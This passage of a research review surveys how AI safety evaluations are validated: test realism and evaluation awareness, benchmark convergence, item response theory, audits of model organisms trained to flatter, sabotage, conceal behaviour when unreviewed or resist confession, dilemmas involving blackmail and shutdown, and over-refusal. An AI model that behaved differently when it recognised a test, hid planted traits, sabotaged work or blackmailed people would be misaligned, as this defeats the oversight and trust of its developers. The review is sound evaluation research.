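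Because the developers refined these measures by checking verbalised awareness, we can't tell from the drop how much silent awareness remained. If the invented coding agent merely stopped commenting on tests, r would stay at 90 per cent and the measured rate would stay at 2.8 per cent.

Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took less unprompted initiative. The developers read these transcripts and found that some models had missed or ignored the subtler opportunities. A lower score can therefore mean that the model never engaged with the situation the test was meant to present.

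In March 2026, Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to work with. On coding tasks with an impossible requirement, this raised the realism win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate was still near zero with these materials. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0 per cent, and doing both raised it to 19.3 per cent.

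Other work also suggests that the scenario is the main obstacle. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* found that more natural user messages did not make sycophancy audits harder to distinguish from real conversations, and attributed this to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural structure of the multi-turn exchanges.

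With Petri 3.0, Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, integrated Bloom and introduced an add-on called Dish. With Dish, the tested model runs inside its production scaffold and uses the real system prompt and tools, while the auditor acts as a human user (Meridian Labs, *Petri Dish*).

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested Dish alongside a method called critique refinement. Another instance of the tested model criticises the auditor's planned action, the auditor revises it, and that instance picks the most realistic version. The table gives realism win rates in per cent.

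| Tested model | General audits, ordinary Petri | General audits, critique refinement | Coding audits, ordinary Petri | Coding audits, Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Every figure is well below 50, so the models could still usually pick out the test. The gains from Dish were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and Dish did not reduce verbalised awareness. Critique refinement did, but a drop in verbalised awareness can be misleading. In a version of the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, the score for verbalised awareness fell from 19 per cent to under 1, but the realism win rate rose only from 3 to 11 per cent, so the model could still identify the test about nine times out of ten.

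Critique refinement increased concerning behaviour in three of the four models and reduced it in GPT-5.5. The more realistic audits also had longer conversations and less blatant requests, so the increase does not show that the three models had behaved well only because they recognised the ordinary audits. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the ordinary audits had often been drastic action, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing, and the realistic audits did not create the conditions for it.

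The audits also followed their instructions less closely. For GPT-5.5, a judge's score for this fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. Evaluators who make a test more realistic should therefore check that it still covers the intended behaviour.

### When awareness leaves the score unchanged

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does outside tests. Anthropic asks for this consistency in Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should act. Some results suggest that awareness of being tested often has little effect on behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the audits became more realistic.

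A non-significant result is weak evidence if the change in awareness was small or the test was short. Suppose a team makes its test more realistic, so that the invented agent recognises 70 per cent of the items instead of 90, and the measured rate rises from 2.8 to 4.4 per cent. The team would need about 2,100 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Kissane and colleagues ran 50 audits per condition, which is enough to detect only a large change.

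Another check is to drop the transcripts in which a model shows awareness of being tested and see whether the result holds. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this for 15 models when comparing their responses to cues in user messages and in tool outputs. No model's difference between the two shrank by more than 0.002. Stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the finding, though the researchers note that judge errors and selection effects remain possible.

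This check can't rule out that a model recognises tests without saying so. If the invented agent recognises 90 per cent of tests but says so in only 30 per cent of all tests, dropping the tests where it says so leaves 60 that it recognised for every 10 that it didn't. The measured rate then rises only from 2.8 to 3.1 per cent, still far below 10 per cent.

Better evidence would come from an experiment that makes the model less likely to recognise a test while keeping the task the same. With an open-weight model, researchers can weaken the internal activity linked to test awareness, but they need to check that the model still works normally, because Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions could make one model return empty replies. With a closed model, a team can run identical tasks in a simulated environment and in the real scaffold, then check whether the model recognised the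 test less often in the real scaffold. The team should repeat the experiment for each new model, since Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted very differently to the same line of text. Where deployment data exist, they provide a more direct comparison.

Making a test more realistic is useful even if the score doesn't change. Suppose a team measures a failure rate of 2.8 per cent and knows only that the agent recognised 90 per cent of the items as tests. All the failures might have occurred on the other 10 per cent, so the failure rate on unrecognised items could be as high as 28 per cent. If the team reduces recognition to 50 per cent and the score stays at 2.8 per cent, that maximum falls to 5.6 per cent, apart from sampling error. The calculation requires an estimate of how often the agent recognises a test, including when it doesn't say so, and no current method measures this directly. A realism win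 rate can't replace that estimate, because a model that can identify a test in a side-by-side comparison may not recognise one while it is working.

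## Checking that scores follow the intended property and not another

A model's refusal scores may agree across generators, judges and formats but still reflect some property other than refusal. More capable models, for instance, might score better on every version of the test because they understand the instructions better. To rule this out, a team needs convergent evidence that the score agrees with other measures of the same property, and discriminant evidence that it differs from measures of other properties.

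### Two properties measured by two methods

The standard way to collect convergent and discriminant evidence comes from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). The paper places reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between measures of the same trait that use methods as similar as possible, while validity is agreement between measures that use methods as different as possible. The paper treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Two tests can correlate because they share either, so a tester needs at least two traits and two methods to tell which one explains the correlation.

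Suppose a team tests a group of models for two properties, refusal of harmful requests and candour (willingness to tell users unwelcome truths). It measures each property with multiple-choice questions and with free-text replies scored by a judge. The table shows invented correlations between the four resulting scores across the models. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two test sets made the same way.

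| | Refusal, multiple choice | Candour, multiple choice | Refusal, free text | Candour, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Candour, multiple choice | 0.66 | (0.90) | | |
| Refusal, free text | 0.30 | 0.06 | (0.90) | |
| Candour, free text | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.66 | (0.90) |

All four tests are highly reliable, but the two refusal tests correlate at only 0.30, while the refusal and candour tests that share a method correlate at 0.66. A model's score therefore depends more on the test method than on the property being tested, a pattern known as a method effect.

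Campbell and Fiske give four conditions for making this comparison systematically. First, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. Second, they should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another in the same way whatever the method, which takes at least three traits to check. The invented tests meet the second condition (0.30 against 0.06) but fail the third (0.30 against 0.66).

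A simple model explains the numbers. Let p be the share of each test's variance due to the property, m the share due to the method, and r the correlation between the two properties, here 0.2. If the two methods have nothing in common, the correlations are as follows.

| The two tests share | Correlation | Table above (p = 0.30, m = 0.60) | Better tests (p = 0.70, m = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property only | p | 0.30 | 0.70 |
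| The method only | m + rp | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Neither | rp | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The better tests also have a reliability of 0.90, so new batches from the same recipes would not distinguish the two cases. Subtracting the last row from the row above it gives the method's share, which is 0.60 in one case and 0.20 in the other.

Methods often overlap. If the two method effects in the first case correlate at 0.5, perhaps because a language model wrote both tests, the two refusal tests will correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.30. A team that looked only at this figure would take it as a good result. But the correlation between tests that share neither label would also rise, from 0.06 to 0.36, so the team should always report both correlations.

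Campbell and Fiske found that published tests did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated with each other at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another test, meant to measure social intelligence, the sense-of-humour questions correlated at 0.30 with the questions on remembering names and faces, but at 0.48 with the comprehension section of an ordinary test of mental ability. These correlations were not evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

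### Benchmarks that share a label

Nobody designed the existing AI benchmarks to measure each property with each method, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's comparisons in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a common label, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

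They first dropped four benchmarks that could barely separate the models and four whose rankings depended on whether models obeyed formatting rules. In one of the latter four, the instructions specified a single-word answer although 52 of the 1,000 items had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those with the same capability label ranked models fairly consistently, but those with the same safety label often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. The average correlation within a label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. This gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so it does not come only from old, weak models.

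Among capability benchmarks, reasoning benchmarks correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another, so agreement among the reasoning benchmarks is poor evidence that they measure reasoning in particular.

Refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42 with over-refusal benchmarks, which reward a model for answering harmless requests that sound harmful. This shows that the two kinds of test measure different behaviour, but it also casts doubt on reading a refusal score as a measure of good judgement. A model that could tell harmful requests from harmless ones would do well on both. The negative correlation suggests that models differ mainly in how readily they refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

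The clearest method effect appeared in tests of social bias. Several benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender. Correlations between scores for different groups on the same benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. If models that are biased about race also tend to be biased about gender, that would raise correlations between benchmarks as well as within them, so it wouldn't by itself explain the difference.

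Desai and colleagues also used a regression to predict how strongly pairs of benchmarks correlate. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared answer and scoring format and 0.138 for a shared label. When they grouped formats only by whether a language model judged the answers, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label coefficient fell to −0.058.

This result is weaker than it looks because the regression has little information to separate format from content. It covers only reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use a language-model judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks does, so any two benchmarks that share judge scoring are also both about refusal. The researchers rescored four benchmarks with a different judge and got nearly the same coefficients. That rules out a quirk of one judge model but doesn't remove the overlap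 between judge scoring and refusal.

The tenth refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, seems to measure something other than refusal. It ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the judged refusal tests, and it correlates at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks. But this is only one benchmark, and Gringras's approach of presenting the same items in both formats measures the effect of format better, provided the scorer stays the same.

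### Safety scores that follow general capability

Two years earlier, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks on a common scale and computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

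The researchers then correlated this score with safety benchmarks. The correlations were 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, both of which developers used to measure alignment with human preferences. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so MT-Bench behaved much like another capability test. A developer could train a larger model and advertise the resulting rise in such a score as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

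They also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A test that assigned scores at random would correlate with nothing. Nor does a high correlation prove that a benchmark is bad, because a more capable model may really be better at doing what its users intend. A more informative check is whether two safety tests still agree once capability is taken into account. If the tests correlate with each other at r₁₂ and with capability at r₁ and r₂, the partial correlation is

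(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Suppose two refusal tests correlate at 0.60 and each correlates with capability at 0.70. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is 0.11/0.51, or 0.22. Their shared correlation with capability would then predict most of their agreement.

Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability in this way, but suggest doing so in future work. They extended Ren and colleagues' question by asking which label best suits a particular benchmark. Their main example was BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model could answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

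BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average difference, ignoring signs, was 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because some major releases, including those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, included BBQ accuracy but no other bias result from the researchers' set of benchmarks.

One weakness of the comparison is that the other bias benchmarks hardly correlate with each other, so almost any benchmark would correlate weakly with them as a group. The difference of 0.15 is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends on reasoning, but not that the other benchmarks measure bias better.

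### What item response theory adds

Correlations between total scores cannot show whether the items within a test measure the same thing. Item response theory, which Spagliardi and colleagues used to shorten safety tests, analyzes the replies to individual items. A safe reply counts as a correct answer, and its probability depends on the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b and discrimination a.

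For an item with b = 0 and a = 1, a model with an ability of 1 gives a safe reply 73 per cent of the time, and a model with an ability of −1 does so 27 per cent. If a = 3, the figures are 95 and 5 per cent, so the item separates the two models much more sharply. "Ability" here means only a position on a scale, which may reflect a tendency to refuse rather than a skill.

The theory assumes that, among models with the same θ, a safe reply to one item says nothing about the reply to another. If equally able models that pass one copyright item also tend to pass the others, the test must be picking up something besides θ. Researchers can allow for this by giving each model two or more abilities:

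P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Each item now has a separate discrimination for each ability, and d sets how easy the item is overall. To decide whether to include the second ability, researchers hide some of the replies, fit the model to the rest with and without that ability, and see which version predicts the hidden replies better. Fit to the visible replies is a poor guide because adding abilities always improves it.

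*BenchMIRT*, released by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in September 2026, applies this method to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The researchers did not give the program any information about what each benchmark was for. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which they identified as safety and general reasoning. Repeating the analysis from scratch produced the same two dimensions.

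BBQ scores aligned much more with reasoning than with safety, which supports Desai and colleagues' finding with different models and a different method. Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, also aligned much more with reasoning, but models that reasoned better had lower safety scores because the test counts a failure to supply the knowledge as the safe result. A model can therefore do well either by refusing or by lacking the knowledge. Ai2 concludes that a single score can combine several signals, not that these benchmarks are faulty.

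### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected replies from up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. Using the 134 models with complete scores, they then looked for a smaller set of factors that could explain how these abilities correlate. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent.

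The researchers named the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third test of harmful requests are at one end of this factor, and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, is at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and each correlates with OR-Bench-Hard at about −0.7. The second factor, truthfulness, combines TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third factor, contextual harm, combines AdvBench and a set of health questions.

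A plain average of the eight benchmarks therefore combines scores that can move in opposite directions. A model that starts refusing everything scores higher on the five benchmarks made up of harmful requests and lower on OR-Bench-Hard, but the average does not show this trade-off.

The names of the factors are less certain. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. The scoring may explain this. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use language-model judges, while the two on the contextual-harm factor are the only ones that use string matching, which searches replies for set phrases. This third factor could be a method effect. The researchers could test this by rescoring their stored AdvBench replies with the HarmBench judge. If AdvBench then joined the refusal factor, "contextual harm" would have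 been the wrong name. The researchers say that the names only summarise patterns and that they cannot tell from the data whether there are two factors or three.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used the theory to look for models with suspect results. Person-fit statistics measure how surprising a model's pattern of replies is, given its ability. Suppose a model has chances of 95, 90, 50, 20 and 10 per cent of passing five items. It has a 31 per cent chance of passing exactly the three easiest and a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing exactly the three hardest, although both patterns give the same total score.

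In their experiment, system prompts told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts asked for this caution on every item, some only in the model's weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. At a threshold that also flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models, person-fit detected 90 per cent of the runs that targeted a category and 97 per cent of those with a trigger. It detected only 35 per cent of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks much like one that is simply stricter. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate detected 84 per cent of those runs.

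This offers limited help with evaluation awareness. If a model recognises every test and always behaves well in tests, its pattern of replies will look normal. The model's earlier estimate will also come from tests, so there may be no change to detect. The experiment also used prompted models, and a model trained to hide its behaviour could be harder to catch.

### Several dimensions inside HarmBench

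Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether a single tendency to refuse explains models' replies to one benchmark. They started with the 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and four of its datasets. On three of these, models passed 92 to 94 per cent of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The three datasets would appear to agree very well, mainly because nearly every model passes nearly every item.

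Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67 per cent, was still informative. Its 398 usable items are 199 direct requests, 99 requests with a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the replies and tested whether assuming a single ability or a separate ability for each type of request predicted them better.

The errors were measured by log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the method gave to the actual result. The best version with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322, and the version with three had 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the actual result rose from 72 to 77 per cent. A simpler version with one ability had a log-loss of 0.470, but using it as the baseline would exaggerate the gain from using three abilities. Its poor result probably reflects trouble with fitting, since an even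 simpler version had a log-loss of 0.330.

Copyright accounts for much of the separation. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a song depends on whether the model has memorised it, which has little to do with judging harm. Without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still helped in all five random splits of the data, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. This raises the typical probability given to the observed outcome by about one percentage point, so a team could reasonably treat the two types as nearly one property for a rough ranking. Ai2 also found that both types align with safety much more than the copyright items do.

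Stewart and colleagues ran a second check, called differential item functioning. If a test measures only refusal, models with equal refusal ability should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever developed them. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single score, 13 items still favoured one developer. When they matched the models on separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright items, only one item did. This fits the view that the single score mixes different behaviours. But the separate scores were calculated from the same items being checked, so matching on them could also have hidden real differences between the developers. The groups were small too, with 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic.

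### Reconciling the results on refusal

The studies seem to disagree about whether refusal is one property.

| Study | Models | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | One ability per benchmark | HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | Replies to single HarmBench items | Three abilities predict better than one |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | Rankings on ten refusal benchmarks | Correlations vary widely, and some are near or below zero |

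The first two results are compatible because a total can follow one tendency closely even if its items depend on several. If models' scores vary by the same amount on each of HarmBench's three types of item, and the types correlate as Stewart and colleagues estimate, a perfectly reliable test made only of direct requests would correlate at 0.93 with the HarmBench total, even though the total includes copyright items. A correlation of 0.89 with SORRY-Bench is therefore no evidence that HarmBench measures only one thing.

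The two studies also used different items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' version of HarmBench has 296 items, of which 196 are direct requests, so at least half of the contextual and copyright items are missing. This would make the benchmark more uniform.

The weak agreement in Desai and colleagues' study comes from a wider choice of benchmarks, including requests in other languages, requests disguised by jailbreaks and the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench. The ten benchmarks make 45 pairs, nine of which involve the multiple-choice test. One pair can correlate at 0.89 even if many others do not. Similarly, Khan and Hadfield-Menell's benchmarks agreed on fraud but not on privacy.

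Correlations between tests, like reliability, tend to be higher when the models differ more. If two tests correlate at 0.89 in a varied group of models, they will correlate at only about 0.70 in a group whose scores on one test are half as spread out, assuming the relationship between the tests stays the same. A team choosing between a few well-trained models can therefore expect less agreement between tests than a study that also includes small models from 2023.

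Finally, Desai and colleagues cut off replies to refusal prompts after 200 tokens, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed 1,024. A model that begins with a warning and then helps could look safe under the shorter limit. No study has varied all of these features separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

The high correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores supports using either benchmark to rank a varied group of models by how strictly they refuse direct requests. It doesn't show that a high-scoring model protects copyright, refuses requests made in other formats, or can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

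### Running the check with few models

Campbell and Fiske's method works best when at least one of the tests is already somewhat trusted. Safety evaluation has no validated reference test, so Desai and colleagues compare each benchmark with a group of others and treat a poor result as a reason to read that benchmark's items. If most of the group shares an error, the one sound benchmark will look like the outlier.

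Models are also scarce, so correlations across them are imprecise. With 53 independent models, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.68. But models from the same family are similar, and if the 53 models carried only as much information as 31 independent ones, the interval would widen to 0.18 to 0.73. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) instead selected 114 models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

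Item response theory needs even more data because it estimates separate parameters for every item. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning that 30 models are too few to estimate them well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28 per cent of their apparent discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme values raised this to 68 per cent. A team with a dozen models is better off using correlations between total scores and reporting the uncertainty in those correlations.

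Low correlations also mean little if the team has defined refusal as a composite. The team should then compare scores on each part with scores from other tests of that part.

A small version of the check is feasible because Desai and colleagues have published their models' replies and scores. The refusal team could run its new test on 30 of those models, chosen from different families, and compare the resulting ranking with the published ones. Before comparing them, the team should write down the correlations it expects, such as high with judged refusal tests, clearly positive with the multiple-choice refusal test, and low with reasoning. If the new test correlates at 0.2 with the refusal tests and 0.6 with reasoning, the team should read the items that strong reasoners pass and weak ones fail. It may find that the weaker models misunderstood the requests and that the judge counted their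 confused replies as help.

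## Checking scores against behaviour outside the test

A team needs information about a model from outside its test scores to find an error that all its tests share. Researchers can give a model a known trait, change a trait and see whether the score changes too, or check what the model does in real use.

### Models with a known trait

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) suggests starting from the null hypothesis that a test can't detect the trait. The evaluator can reject that hypothesis if the test picks out enough model organisms with the trait across varied scaffolds and situations. Bloom did this for nine of its ten quirks.

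A test that passes this check is not useless, but it may still miss the cases that matter. Suppose a team tests coding agents for false claims about finished work. An ordinary agent makes such claims in 5 per cent of tasks, and an organism trained to make them does so in 80 per cent. A hundred tasks per agent are plenty to tell these two apart. Another agent makes false claims in 10 per cent of tasks, twice as often as the ordinary one. With a hundred tasks per agent, the team would detect that difference only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, the team would need about 430 tasks per agent.

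More tasks won't help if the mild trait takes a different form from the strong one. The organism may say that all the checks passed when it ran none, while a careless agent may describe a partial check in words that suggest a full one. If the judge scores replies from 1 to 10 and counts only scores of 7 or more as failures, the careless agent's typical score could rise from 2 to 5 without changing its failure rate. The team therefore needs organisms with the trait at different strengths, and ideally some models whose trait nobody planted.

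In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

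With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Giving the agent transcripts from Petri instead lowered the rate to 30.9 per cent, but the effect depended on the behaviour. The agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts and 17 without them. It detected concern about animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without them.

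How the models were trained mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a detection rate for models trained one way may not hold for models trained another way. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training may leave traces that make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed in a more diffuse way.

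AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so it measures how often an auditor finds a real trait but not how often it wrongly flags a benign model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of Claude, two of them benign and three meant to sabotage Anthropic's work. They then ran a light version of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit as a blind test. A researcher with two hours and the automated agent's results classified all five correctly.

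On its own, the automated audit identified only one saboteur, which the researchers had trained to do as much damage as possible. The other two had average misalignment scores similar to those of the benign models, although in some transcripts they clearly committed sabotage and even stated their intention. Averaging over thousands of transcripts hid this evidence, which the researcher found by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

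All three saboteurs scored higher on misalignment than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but so did the two benign models. A comparison with the released model alone would have suggested that the average score detects sabotage, when the higher scores were probably a side effect of the extra training. The control for a model organism should therefore be a model with similar training but without the trait.

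The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did, and there were only three. Detecting all three is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent.

A hidden trigger makes detection harder. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five model organisms that misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review their replies. For example, one leaves out obvious risks and another leaves tasks unfinished. Under ten standard attacks for drawing out hidden behaviour, the organisms misbehaved about as often as their matched controls. New prompts without the trigger would probably have given the same result.

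Kane and colleagues' alternative is to train a small share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour and compare the result with training all of them. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer parameters to show it openly. The method distinguished models with a planted behaviour from their controls, and it also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make the model Qwen3.6 pretend to have run code, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of its parameters trained, Qwen reached 64 per cent of the fully trained level for pretending to run code and zero for the other two behaviours. The researchers haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and an auditor still has to guess which behaviour to look for.

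A test score may also reflect damage done by the training. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published organisms that apply a hidden rule to yes-or-no decisions. On average, they kept 86 per cent of the original model's chat quality but scored 47 per cent on how natural their reasoning looked, where 100 per cent means indistinguishable from the original. A judge could flag such a model for its odd prose without noticing the trait. Damage can also hide a trait. In another set of 19 organisms, one method of reading a model's internal activity revealed the trait better when the organism had kept more of its general knowledge.

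Wang and colleagues recommend checking that an organism shows the trait, doesn't show it when the trigger is absent, keeps its general abilities and still sounds natural. They also make organisms more realistic by blending the trained weights with the original ones:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original + q × trained

A team could use q to make a series of organisms, from q = 1 down to one that is barely changed, and find where its test stops detecting the trait. The team would have to measure how often each organism shows the trait, because halving the weight change may not halve the behaviour.

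### Changing the property or only the style

Borsboom's condition for validity is that variations in the property being measured cause variations in the score. An evaluator can test this by changing the property while keeping the style fixed, then changing the style while keeping the property fixed. The table shows how scores on a refusal test should respond.

| Change to the model | Score that measures refusal | Score that measures apologies |
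|---|---|---|
| Withholds harmful help more often, in the same tone | Rises | Stays the same |
| Apologises more often, but helps just as much | Stays the same | Rises |
| Withholds help and apologises more often | Rises | Rises |

Ordinary safety training often resembles the case in the last row, so a better score afterwards is weak evidence that the test measures refusal. The evaluator also needs a separate way to confirm that the property changed, such as having people read replies to requests unlike those in the test.

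Anthropic found a clear case of a test score improving without an improvement in the property it was meant to measure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Adding good ethical reasoning to the training examples reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

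Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A regenerated test would probably not have revealed this, because its new dilemmas would also have resembled the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from those in its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

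A second dataset, about a twenty-eighth the size, consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on it reduced misbehaviour on the test by as much as training on the larger set of dilemmas, and gave the best overall result on the audit. Two models could therefore have the same test score for different reasons. The original test may have measured Claude's conduct fairly until developers trained on similar dilemmas, so a team should repeat its validity checks after any such training.

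Evaluators can't always tell which changes to a test are only stylistic. In a variant of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. If the name is irrelevant to the property being measured, this is a fault in the test. But Kutasov and colleagues think the new name made the model less likely to keep to the character it had learned in safety training, in which case the test detected a real weakness. Evaluators should decide before the experiment which changes ought not to affect the score.

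### Predictions and behaviour after release

The most direct check is to predict how often a model will misbehave in use, then measure how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast for each kind of misbehaviour was the share of these replies that graders found to show it. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

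OpenAI's existing tests use challenging prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The researchers looked at kinds of disallowed content whose real-world rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation predicted it correctly 92 per cent of the time. Challenging prompts can still show how a model handles difficult requests, but these results are a reason not to use changes in their scores to forecast changes in everyday use.

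Across 60 forecasts for three models, the rates predicted by simulation had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Some of that agreement is easy to achieve, because misbehaviour that is common in one model is often common in the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

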